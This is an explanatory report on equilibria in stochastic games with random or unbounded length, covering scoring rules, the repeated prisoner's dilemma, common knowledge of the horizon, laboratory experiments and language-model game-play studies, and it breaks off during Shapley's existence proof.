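# Equilibria of stochastic games with uncertain or unbounded duration: existence and computation

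## What is a stochastic game, and how is a play without a fixed end scored?

A stochastic game is played in stages. At each stage the players face a situation, called the state, and all choose an action at the same time. The state and the actions determine what each player earns at that stage and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, mostly call it a *Markov game*.

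*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) uses climate policy as its example. Each country chooses how much to cut its emissions. Cuts cost money now but lower the chance of a move to a persistently worse climate, and each country's best choice depends on what the others do. The game has no known last stage, which is a problem because the usual way to solve a game in stages is to start at the last one and work backwards. It is also not obvious how to add up an endless series of payoffs.

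### The model

A finite stochastic game consists of

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states, with a known starting state;
- a finite set of actions for each player in each state;
- stage payoffs: r(z, a) lists what each player earns when the state is z and the players choose the combination of actions a;
- transition probabilities: p(z′ | z, a) is the chance that the next state is z′.

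Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* sets out the standard version, in which every player sees the current state and remembers all earlier states and actions. The players choose their actions simultaneously, learn what the others chose, and collect their payoffs. Chance then picks the next state. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty, when there is only one player, and to an ordinary repeated game when there is only one state. An *absorbing state* is a state that play can never leave.

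*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) includes a small two-player game with only one state in which the players' choices matter. Player 1 picks the row, player 2 picks the column, and the number in that cell is what player 2 pays player 1. A star means that play moves to an absorbing state, where player 2 pays the same amount at every later stage whatever either player does.

| | Left | Right |
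|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1* |
| **Bottom** | 1* | 0* |

Suppose the players choose Top and Left at stages 1 and 2. Each time, player 1 earns 0 and the state doesn't change. At stage 3 player 1 chooses Top again, but player 2 switches to Right. Player 1 earns 1, and play enters an absorbing state where player 1 earns 1 at every later stage. The payoff stream is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and so on. If player 1 had chosen Bottom at stage 3, the stream would have been all zeros.

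So Bottom is a gamble that settles everything at once, for good or ill. Top is safe, but against Left it earns nothing and merely puts the decision off. How much the delay costs depends on how many stages remain, which is where the length of the game comes in. (The transitions here are all certain. In most stochastic games they are not, and the same pair of actions may lead to different states on different occasions.)

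### Strategies, equilibrium and value

A strategy gives a player's action, or the probabilities of the player's actions, for every situation that might come up. Strategies differ in how much of the past they use.

A *stationary* strategy depends only on the current state, for example "play Top with probability 2/3 for as long as the game is open". A *Markov* strategy may also depend on the stage number, for example "play Top with probability 21/34 at stage 1, 4/7 at stage 2 and 1/2 at stage 3". A *history-dependent* strategy may depend on everything the player has seen.

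Renault's game is too simple to show why memory is useful, because only one history, repeated Top and Left, keeps the game open. The two-player model in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* shows this better. The players are in a richer or a poorer state and play a prisoner's dilemma in both. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's by an amount that depends on the state, while defecting changes neither. In one version, mutual cooperation leads to the richer state and anything else leads to the poorer one. A stationary strategy can respond to being in the poorer state but not to which player's defection led there. A strategy with memory can take that into account, for example by cooperating until the other player has defected once and then never cooperating again.

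A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The deviating player may use any strategy, including a history-dependent one, even if the equilibrium is stationary. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, where ε is a small positive number.

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is the other's loss. It has a *value* if the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest to which player 2 can hold player 1, and the value is then that common number. A strategy that guarantees the value is optimal, and a pair of optimal strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Some work on zero-sum games defines ε-equilibrium through the value. For instance, *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (Feng and Guo, 2026) requires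 each player's strategy to guarantee the value up to ε. A player in such a pair could gain up to 2ε by deviating, so this definition agrees with the one based on gains from deviating, except for a factor of two in ε.

Renault's game shows how a value comes about. If there is only one stage, the best that player 1 can do is to toss a fair coin, and the value is 1/2. Now let there be two stages. Top and Left earn 0 and leave a one-stage game worth 1/2. Top and Right earn 1 twice, as do Bottom and Left, and Bottom and Right earn nothing. Player 1 wants a probability x of Top that brings the same total against either column:

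x · ½ + (1 − x) · 2 = x · 2,

which gives x = 4/7 and a total of 8/7, or 4/7 per stage. Repeating the step for three stages gives 21/34, about 0.62, both as the probability of Top at the start and as the value per stage. The Markov strategy quoted above is therefore the optimal one for the three-stage game. As Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, remarks, stationary strategies are typically not optimal over a fixed number of stages, because good play depends on the time left.

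A player who does not know how many stages are left cannot carry out this strategy, because every number in it comes from counting back from the end.

### Scoring a play

Defining an equilibrium or a value in a long game requires a rule that turns a stream of stage payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃, … into one number. Three rules are common, and the differences between them matter later in this report.

The *n-stage average* is (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n. Every stage up to the nth counts equally, and nothing after it counts.

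The *discounted sum* weights stage t by s(1 − s)ᵗ⁻¹, where s lies between 0 and 1. One can read s as the chance that play stops after any given stage, so later stages count for less because play may never reach them. The factor s in front makes the weights add up to one. Some authors, including Farina, omit it, which multiplies every score by 1/s. This leaves exact equilibria unchanged but changes how large a given ε is relative to the scores. Renault uses "discount factor" for s, while Neyman uses it for 1 − s, as this report does throughout.

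The *long-run average* is the limit of the n-stage averages as n grows, if it exists. Games scored this way are called *undiscounted*.

We compare the stream from the three-stage run above with a steady income of 0.55 per stage. We set n = 4 and s = 1/4 so that the expected length under random stopping is also four stages.

| Score | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0.55 at every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Four-stage average | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.55 |
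| Discounted sum, s = 1/4 | (3/4)² ≈ 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0.55 |

A player scored by the four-stage average takes the steady income. The stream that starts badly scores higher under the other two rules, narrowly under one and by a wide margin under the other. Over longer horizons, the rules give closer values for this stream. Its 100-stage average is 0.98, and its discounted sum with s = 0.01 is about the same.

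Some streams of payoffs have no long-run average because the running average never converges. Neyman describes a stream that pays 1 during stages 1 to 3, 0 during stages 4 to 26, 1 during stages 27 to 255, 0 during stages 256 to 3,124, and so on, with each block much longer than all the earlier ones combined. The average is about 0.12 after 26 stages, 0.91 after 255, 0.07 after 3,124, and 0.94 after 46,655, and it keeps swinging like this forever.

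When the averages don't converge, a play can be scored by their lower or upper limit. The *lower limit* (lim inf) is the highest level below which the averages eventually never fall by more than an arbitrarily small amount. The *upper limit* (lim sup) is the lowest level above which they eventually never rise by more than an arbitrarily small amount. For Neyman's stream these are 0 and 1. Both limits exist whenever stage payoffs are bounded, and they are equal exactly when the averages converge. The lower limit is the cautious choice because it counts only what the averages sustain. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* uses the upper limit for player 1 and gives player 2 the negative of that score. A zero-sum game needs some such convention. If both players scored their own streams by the lower limit, player 1 would get 0 from Neyman's stream and player 2 would get −1,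 which don't sum to zero.

Even when the averages settle, an endless game may have no Nash equilibrium, unlike the finite versions. Renault's game, scored by the long-run average, is an example. Suppose player 1 plays Top with probability 0.99 at every stage. Eventually either player 2 plays Right, and player 1 wins with probability 0.99, or player 1 plays Bottom against Left and wins for certain. By choosing a probability closer to 1, player 1 can guarantee a score as close to 1 as desired, but no strategy guarantees exactly 1. If player 1 always plays Top, player 2 can always play Left, and the score is 0. If player 1 might ever play Bottom, player 2 can play Left until the first stage at which that could happen and Right at that stage, which gives player 1 some chance of scoring 0. The game therefore has value 1 but no Nash equilibrium. It does have an ε-equilibrium for every positive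 ε, and this is the main reason the theory of endless games uses ε.

The long-run average has a second weakness. A strategy that guarantees a good average in the limit may take longer to approach it against some opponents than against others, with no bound on how long. The *uniform* criterion gives a firmer guarantee to a player who expects the game to be long but finite, and it doesn't score infinite plays at all. Player 1 can uniformly guarantee an amount v if, for every ε > 0, there is one strategy and one number N such that the strategy earns an expected average of at least v − ε against every opponent in every game of N stages or more. If player 2 can hold player 1 to v in the same sense, then v is the *uniform value*.

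The 0.99 strategy passes this test. However player 2 plays, the expected number of stages that end in Top and Left is at most 99, and the chance of landing on Bottom and Right is at most 0.01. The expected n-stage average is therefore at least 0.99 − 99/n. This bound is 0.98 at 9,900 stages and rises with n, so player 1 does not need to know whether the game will last ten thousand stages or ten million. The uniform value is 1, because no payoff exceeds 1 and player 1 can guarantee an average as close to 1 as desired in all sufficiently long games by replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1.

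For games whose players' interests are not opposed, the counterpart is a *uniform equilibrium payoff*, which consists of one payoff for each player. For every ε > 0, there must be a single strategy profile that yields roughly these payoffs and is an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long game.

### Where the uncertainty about length comes from

"Nobody knows when it ends" covers several situations that call for different mathematics.

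The length of play may be determined outside the game. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, model the number of stages as a random variable with a finite mean, independent of the chance moves inside the game. The players may receive public signals about this number during play. A fixed length of n stages is the special case in which the random variable can only equal n. A constant probability s of stopping after each stage gives the discounted sum, with an average length of 1/s stages. The players cannot affect when the game ends, so the uncertainty affects only how much each stage counts.

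The end may also depend on what the players do. In Shapley's original model, as the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* explain, each state and pair of moves has its own positive stopping probability. Players can speed up or delay the end, but in a finite game of this kind they cannot put it off forever. In Feng and Guo's game, either player can choose to stop. At each stage, play ends with no further payment if the system has entered a set of failure states. Otherwise, each player decides whether to continue, and if either stops, the final payment depends on who stopped. A player can therefore stop to get out of a bad position. The weight of a later stage depends on the strategies, so one cannot write it down in advance.

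Finally, play may never stop. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* drops Shapley's condition that play ends with probability 1. In practice, this case can be hard to distinguish from the previous one. *Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games* (Ganzfried, Laughlin and Morefield, 2019) mentions a three-player poker tournament in which the state is the number of chips each player holds. The tournament ends when players run out of chips, so the ending depends on their actions. But the rules don't force an end, and play can go on arbitrarily long if everyone keeps folding. An analyst therefore has to assign a value to an endless tournament, even if nobody expects one.

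This is also why a game tree, the usual picture of a game with several moves, is not enough. In a tree, each node is a history, each branch is a way of continuing, and the payoffs are at the tips. Farina notes that one can "unroll" any stochastic game with a fixed number of stages into such a tree. The tree is finite, though it may be enormous. The two-state prisoner's dilemma has four combinations of actions per stage, and so about a trillion different plays over 20 stages.

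If play can return to an earlier state any number of times, the game tree has a branch that never ends, because each return is a new history and needs a new node. That branch has no final node at which to write a payoff. Connecting it back to the earlier node would save space but create a loop, and a tree cannot contain loops. Working backwards from the end also fails, because the branch has no end.

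A constant stopping probability also leaves the length unbounded, but later stages carry little weight. With s = 1/4, everything after stage 20 carries about 0.3% of the total weight, so a tree cut off at that point closely approximates the full game. With the long-run average, no cutoff is safe, because the stages before it have no direct effect on the score.

A game can have an uncertain length and still fit in a finite tree. The naval confrontation that Ganzfried and colleagues study has no fixed number of rounds, but every round that settles nothing adds to a running total of hostility, and the game ends once the total reaches 300. No state before the end can occur twice, so a finite but very large tree would be enough. The poker players who keep folding can return to the same chip counts any number of times, so a finite tree can't represent their game.

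## What changes when nobody knows which stage will be the last?

Suppose that play stops with probability s after every stage, whatever the players have done. Stage 1 is certain to happen. Stage 2 happens if play survives one draw, which has probability 1 − s, and stage t happens if play survives t − 1 draws, which has probability (1 − s)ᵗ⁻¹. A player who adds up payoffs until the game stops therefore expects a total of

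r₁ + (1 − s)r₂ + (1 − s)²r₃ + …

This is s times the discounted sum with discount factor 1 − s. The expected number of stages is 1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s, so multiplying by s divides the expected total payoff by the expected length. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each stage, a player ranks strategies exactly as they would in a game that never ends but in which they care 1% less about each stage than about the one before.

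The same argument works for any random length T that has a finite mean and does not depend on what happens in the game. Stage t contributes to the total only if play gets that far, so the expected total is the sum of P(T ≥ t)·rₜ over all t. The probabilities P(T ≥ t) add up to E[T], because a play of length T counts once in each of the first T terms. Dividing by E[T] gives stage t the weight

wₜ = P(T ≥ t) / E[T].

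These weights add up to one. They never increase from one stage to the next, because a play that reaches stage t + 1 has also reached stage t. Conversely, any weights with both properties come from the random length T with P(T ≥ t) = wₜ/w₁. Here are the weights for three random lengths with a mean of four stages.

| Length | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
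| Exactly 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 7, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Stops with probability 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

(The expected total divided by the expected length is not the same as the expected average per stage. Take the stream 0, 1, 1 and a game that lasts one or three stages with equal probability. The expected total is 1 and the mean length is 2, which gives 1/2. The average per stage is 0 in the short game and 2/3 in the long one, which gives 1/3. The weights above follow the first method, in which long plays count for more.)

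### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The weights determine how much each stage counts, but the players' incentives also depend on what they expect to come next. The prisoner's dilemma shows this clearly. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players know there will be exactly 1,000 rounds. In round 1,000, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect. In round 999, both know the other will defect in the last round no matter what, so neither can be rewarded for cooperating or punished for defecting. Both defect again, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1.

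This conclusion does not depend on the players reasoning backwards. If a Nash equilibrium included any cooperation, there would be a last round in which someone cooperates with positive probability. That player would gain by defecting in that round and lose nothing later, because the other player would defect in every later round anyway. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, an early version of a paper discussed below, notes that even correlated equilibria, in which a mediator gives the players private recommendations, lead to defection in every round.

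Now let the game stop with probability s after each round. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a strategy known as *Grim*. A player who sticks to it scores 3. A player who defects at once gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, which scores 5s + (1 − s). Cooperation pays if

3 ≥ 5s + (1 − s), that is, if 1 − s ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The comparison is the same in every round that play reaches, because the chance of stopping never changes. The threat is also credible, since a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too. So cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game that lasts two rounds on average, although it cannot be one in a game that lasts exactly 1,000 rounds. Constant defection is also an equilibrium for every s.

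Defecting against Grim gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. So for any random game length, Grim is an equilibrium exactly when, in each round that play can reach, the expected number of later rounds is at least one. The chance of stopping can vary from round to round. For example, the language-model experiments in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) guarantee 200 rounds and then continue with probability 0.75 after each round. From round 200 on, the expected number of later rounds is always three, which would be more than enough for Grim to be an equilibrium in this prisoner's dilemma.

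If a game is equally likely to last any number of rounds from one to seven, cooperation fails. Players who reach round 7 know that it is the last, so both defect there. Expecting this, they also defect in round 6, and so on back to the first round. The same reasoning applies whenever everyone knows some upper limit on the length, knows that the others know it, and so on, so uncertainty about the length is not enough to sustain cooperation.

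The unravelling also depends on requiring an exact equilibrium. In the game of exactly 1,000 rounds, the best a player can do against Grim is to cooperate for 999 rounds and defect in the last, which gains 2 in total, or 0.002 per round. Grim is therefore a 0.002-equilibrium, even though the only exact equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

### When the end is known but not commonly known

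Something is *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Each step of backward induction requires one more of these layers. To write off round 999, player 1 must know that player 2 knows that round 1,000 is the last. To write off round 998, player 1 must also know that player 2 knows that player 1 knows that round 1,000 is the last.

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012) reports an experiment in which one player is told the true number of rounds, the other is told a number that is five too low, and neither knows which of the two they received. If the game lasts 25 rounds, the player who sees 20 knows that it ends after round 20 or 25, and the player who sees 25 knows that it ends after round 25 or 30. The first player can't rule out that the second saw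 25 and so thinks 30 possible. In that case, the second can't rule out that the first saw 30 and thinks 35 possible. Each further step of this reasoning adds five rounds, so no upper limit is common knowledge, although both players know that the end is near. Both defection throughout and cooperation up to the second-last round are equilibrium outcomes, and many participants did cooperate.

How much ignorance does cooperation need? Very little, as Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*. His result covers any one-shot game, not just the prisoner's dilemma. Take any payoffs that the players could reach on average and that give each of them at least what that player can secure alone. Some finitely repeated version of the game, with a suitable small uncertainty about its length, has a subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains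 an equilibrium after every history) with approximately these payoffs. The uncertainty is small in three ways:

- the players always know the length to within a fixed number of rounds K;
- with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, and the chain of "each knows that the other knows" holds for about εT layers;
- the deviation of the length from its mean is exponentially small.

With 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.01, the players would almost always know the exact length, but the chain of mutual knowledge would be only ten layers deep. Unravelling the whole game would take about a thousand layers. This rough argument shows only why the theorem is plausible, but it explains why very accurate knowledge of the end can fall far short of common knowledge.

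Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, notes that Neyman's construction allows small inconsistencies between the players' beliefs, and gives a more everyday example. Two partners work on a joint project. Each privately knows when they will leave, and the project ends when the first one leaves. Working might, for example, lower a partner's own payoff by 1 and raise the other's by 3. A partner shirks in their own last period but still works in the period before, because the other partner probably expects to stay longer and will work next time only if nobody has shirked. If the leaving dates are independent, with a constant chance of leaving in each period, the partners can sustain this cooperation whenever the project survives each period with probability at least 1/3. The condition would be the same if they did not know their own leaving dates, but cooperation would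 collapse if both dates were public.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when the two partners are likely to leave on the same date, for instance because both work for a firm that may go bankrupt. A partner near the end then suspects that the other is too. With these payoffs, the simple strategy fails once the model sets the two dates equal with probability 1/2 or more. Salmi proves that cooperation is still possible then, for any probability below one except a sequence of values that the proof does not cover. The partners work for a long time and start to randomise as their own leaving dates approach. A partner who sees the other still working therefore becomes more confident that the other will not leave soon. The average payoff approaches that of full cooperation as the chance of leaving in any one period goes to zero.

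### Public news about the remaining length

In many situations, all players receive the same news during play about when the game will end. Neyman and Sorin analyse this case for two-player zero-sum games. The random length T and the public signals about it form an *uncertain duration process*, written Θ, with one signal before stage 1 and one after each stage. A signal might reveal the exact length, indicate that a long game is more likely, or show only that play has not stopped yet. The players can adapt to the signals, so the distribution of T alone no longer determines the value.

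They compute the value with an operator Ψ that Shapley introduced. Let f list what each state would be worth if play moved there. Then Ψ(f) gives, for each state, the value of a one-stage game in which player 1 earns the stage payoff plus the expected worth of the next state. If the game is known to last n stages, ordinary backward induction applies Ψ n times, starting from zero, to get the total value Vₙ = Ψⁿ(0).

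With public signals, let h be the list of signals so far and V(h) the value of the rest of the game in each state. The recursive formula is

V(h) = Ψ( E[ V(h, next signal) | h ] ),

where V is zero once play has ended. The average is inside Ψ because the players must act before they hear the next signal. Averaging V over the very first signal gives V_Θ, the value of the whole game, and dividing by the mean length gives the *normalised value* v_Θ = V_Θ/E[T]. With a constant stopping probability, every stage looks the same from the players' point of view, and the formula shrinks to V = Ψ((1 − s)V).

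Renault's game with Top and Bottom can illustrate the method. Suppose that it lasts one or three stages with equal probability, and that the players find out only by seeing whether play stops after stage 1. If play goes on, two stages remain, and they are worth 8/7 in total. Top and Left at stage 1 are therefore worth ½ · 8/7 = 4/7. Top and Right earn 1 at every stage, which is 2 on average, as do Bottom and Left. Bottom and Right earn nothing. Player 1 plays Top with the probability x that makes the two columns equally good,

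x · 4/7 + (1 − x) · 2 = x · 2,

so x = 7/12, the total value is 7/6, and the normalised value is 7/12. Other durations with the same mean give slightly different results.

| Duration with a mean of two stages | Normalised value |
|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 |
| 1 or 3, not announced | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |
| Stops with probability 1/2 after each stage | 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 |
| 1 or 3, announced before stage 1 | 10/17 ≈ 0.588 |

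The two versions with one or three stages put the same weights on the stages, but their values differ because announcing the length lets both players choose their first action to suit it.

If the length has no upper limit, the recursion has no last stage to start from. Neyman and Sorin cut the game off at stage n, solve it, and let n grow. Because the expected length is finite, the contribution of the stages after n becomes negligible. They also need a bound on V(h) proportional to the expected remaining length. Without it, the equations can have spurious solutions, because one can choose almost any starting value and push the error forward along a branch that never ends.

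The formula also implies that, if both players see the state, each has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state and on what the public signals imply about the time left. This reduces to the state and the number of remaining stages when the length is known, and to the state alone when the stopping probability is constant. The value is therefore the same whether or not the players can see each other's past actions.

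Neyman and Sorin prove that if a game has a uniform value, the normalised value v_Θ converges to it as the expected length E[T] goes to infinity, whatever the shape of the duration process. In Renault's game, the uniform value is 1. With a constant stopping probability s, the normalised value is 1/(1 + √s), which is 0.76 for a mean of ten stages and 0.99 for a mean of 10,000. With exactly ten stages it is 0.75, and this fixed-length value also approaches 1 as the number of stages grows.

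For the proof, suppose that a strategy earns an average of at least w − ε in every game of N stages or more. In shorter games, its total payoff can fall short of w − ε per stage by at most a fixed amount, roughly N times the largest payoff. The expected total is therefore at least (w − ε)E[T] minus that amount, which becomes negligible after dividing by E[T] when E[T] is large. In Renault's game, the earlier bound for playing Top with probability 0.99 still holds with E[T] in place of n, even if many plays are very short. Player 1 doesn't need to know anything about the duration, and the bound holds even if player 2 knows the exact length from the start.

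A similar argument works for several players whose interests are not opposed. If a strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long game of known length, then for any ε′ > ε it is an ε′-equilibrium in every game of uncertain length with a large enough mean. This is consistent with the unravelling of the prisoner's dilemma, because the gain from defecting in the last round is at most 2, which becomes negligible when divided by a large mean length.

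Some games have no uniform value, for example because the players cannot see each other's actions. Neyman and Sorin nevertheless obtain limits in several such cases, under conditions that vary with the game:

- In a finite zero-sum stochastic game with a publicly known state, v_Θ converges whatever the players learn about each other's actions. The recursive formula gives the same value in all these versions, and the version with full observation has a uniform value.
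- More generally, suppose that the discounted value moves only a finite total distance as s shrinks to zero. Then v_Θ converges to the same limit as the discounted value, provided that the expected remaining length never rises during play. A game that will probably stop after stage 1 but otherwise lasts for 1,000 stages violates this condition, because surviving stage 1 is good news.
- If chance picks one of several payoff tables at the start and each player learns only part of the result, v_Θ converges as well, and its distance from the limit is at most a constant divided by √E[T].

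In the last case it matters that the news is public. If the players have different information about the length, or if public signals about it depend on the hidden payoff table, v_Θ may fail to converge.

### What people do under random and fixed endings

People might cooperate more in longer random games only because they expect more rounds, so comparing short and long random games can't show whether they care about the ending rule. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the two explanations. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a participant publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round, and play continued with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, everyone knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the mean lengths of the random games.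 No two students met in more than one game, and the pairing prevented a student's choices from affecting the behaviour of anyone they would meet later.

These are the shares of students who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three games of each treatment, when they were still learning.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of 4 rounds | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
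| Exactly 4 rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| Random, mean of 2 rounds | 30.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 13.3% | 6.9% | – | – |

The first round is the fairest comparison, since the expected number of rounds still to come is the same under both rules. After that, this number falls in the fixed-length game but stays the same in the random one. In the last round of the four-round fixed game, cooperation was about as low as in one-shot games (9% to 10%).

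Dal Bó also tested whether the exact threshold matters. He used two payoff tables for which the formula above gives critical continuation probabilities of 35/65 ≈ 0.54 and 25/55 ≈ 0.45. At a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome only with the second table. Both players cooperated in 18.8% of rounds with the second table and in 3.2% with the first. This is good evidence for the theory, although 18.8% is far from full cooperation.

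The theory does less well on fixed endings, where a third of the students cooperated in the first of four rounds. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) had already offered an explanation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. A selfish player who thinks the other might reward cooperation has a reason to cooperate early on to protect a good reputation. Inexperience probably plays a part too. Cooperation in Dal Bó's four-round games fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth, while in games with random endings and the same mean length it rose from 40% to 46%. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) let each student play between 23 and 77 games with random endings, and likewise found that cooperation declined to low levels with experience where it could not be an equilibrium.

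Normann and Wallace (2004), however, compared a known end, an unknown end and two random endings in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, and found that the rule had no significant effect on how often people cooperated. In Dal Bó's data, the gap in cooperation between random and fixed endings was about 9 percentage points in the first game and 25 in the tenth, so it could easily go undetected in a study of inexperienced players.

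People also don't treat discounting and random stopping as the same thing. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) created the same discount rate in several ways, including random termination. Participants defected more and used Grim less where they expected longer interactions, even though the discount rate was the same. The equivalence at the start of this section holds for players who care only about expected totals, which may not be true of people in a laboratory.

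### The same test with language models

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's comparison with six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each prompt gave one of Dal Bó's payoff tables and either a continuation probability (0, 1/2 or 3/4) or a fixed length (one, two or four rounds). Like the students, the models cooperated more when future interaction was possible. But they applied such rules more rigidly than people did and reacted less to changes in the game.

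Language models can respond very differently to a higher chance of stopping. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini became less forgiving as that chance rose from 10% to 25%. The rate at which it returned to cooperating after being exploited fell from 3.4% to 1.7%. At 75% it defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving between 10% and 25%. The paper describes this as contrary to game theory, which seems too strong. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both cooperation and defection can be equilibria at either of these stopping probabilities, so the theory does not determine which way behaviour should move.

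Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined whether models reason back from the end or only recognise the type of game. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing raised the group's total but lowered the contributor's own payoff. The models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite game with a stated continuation probability than when it described a fixed number of rounds. But their contributions did not drop in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. The models seem to associate indefinite games with cooperation without reasoning back from a known end.

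Other models do react to the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games with a known end. Some cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, while others mostly kept cooperating to the end. Defecting in the last round is only the first step of backward induction, which, carried through, leads to defection from round 1.

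Much of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and only Zheng and colleagues matched the expected lengths, so we can infer little from it about how the newest models respond to an uncertain end. It's also easy to test models against the wrong prediction. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and stopped it after at most 15 rounds. The models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time, and the first version of the paper scored this as a departure from backward induction, even though nobody had told the models when the game would end. The second version corrects the mistake, since conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when players think another round is likely enough.

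## Why does an equilibrium always exist when every stage may be the last?

A game that may stop after any stage has no fixed last stage from which to work backwards, so Shapley used an equation to find the value of each state. Each state's value at one stage depends on the values of the states at the next. The game that remains at the next stage has the same form, so the same list of values must appear on both sides of the equation. Shapley proved in 1953 that in two-player zero-sum games exactly one list satisfies the equation, and that each player can guarantee those values with a stationary strategy.

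### One stage with a promise attached

In Shapley's model, player 2 pays player 1 the amount r(z, a, b) when the state is z and the players choose a and b. Play then stops with some positive probability, which may depend on z, a and b, and otherwise moves to state z′ with probability p(z′ | z, a, b). Payments add up until play stops. Let s be the smallest stopping probability and M the largest absolute stage payoff. Play reaches stage t with probability at most (1 − s)ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected total lies between −M/s and M/s.

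Now suppose that the players will play only one more stage, and that if play then moves to z′, player 1 receives a promised amount f(z′) and everything is over. In state z they face an ordinary matrix game with the entries

r(z, a, b) + Σ p(z′ | z, a, b) f(z′).

The first term is the current reward and the second is the value of the next state. In one of Vrieze's examples, from *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes*, fishing companies choose their quotas, and the two terms are this year's catch and the fish left for later years.

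By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite matrix game has a value if the players may randomise. T(f)(z) denotes the value of this game. T is the operator Ψ from the discussion of public signals, except that the probabilities of the next states now sum to less than one.

Here is a game with a single state.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, then play continues with probability 1/2 | 0, then play stops |
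| **Bottom** | 0, then play stops | 1, then play stops |

If continuing is worth v, Top and Left are worth 1 + v/2 in total. Player 1 chooses the probability x of Top that makes both columns equally good:

x(1 + v/2) = 1 − x.

This gives x = 2/(4 + v) and T(v) = 1 − x = (2 + v)/(4 + v). Applying T n times to v = 0 gives the value of the game if it had to end after n stages. This procedure is called *value iteration*, and the starting number turns out not to matter.

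| Applications of T | Starting from 0 | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.8571 |
| 2 | 0.5556 | 0.5882 |
| 3 | 0.5610 | 0.5641 |
| 4 | 0.5615 | 0.5618 |

Both columns approach the number that T leaves unchanged. Setting v = (2 + v)/(4 + v) gives v² + 3v − 2 = 0, so v = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.5616. (The other root, about −3.56, is not a solution of the game. The formula for T assumes that both players randomise, which they stop doing when v is below −2. Top and Left then lose player 1 money, and T(v) is simply 0.)

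### Why there is exactly one solution

The proof, as the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* set it out, rests on two facts.

The first is that if the payoffs of two matrix games differ by at most d in every cell, their values differ by at most d. This is because either player can use an optimal strategy from one game in the other, and the payoff it guarantees falls by at most d.

The second is where the stopping probability comes in. Take two lists of promises, f and g, that differ by at most D in any state. The matrices they produce have the same stage payoffs, so their cells differ only through the promises, and play survives to collect a promise with probability at most 1 − s. The cells therefore differ by at most (1 − s)D. Combining the two facts gives

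max |T(f) − T(g)| ≤ (1 − s) · max |f − g|.

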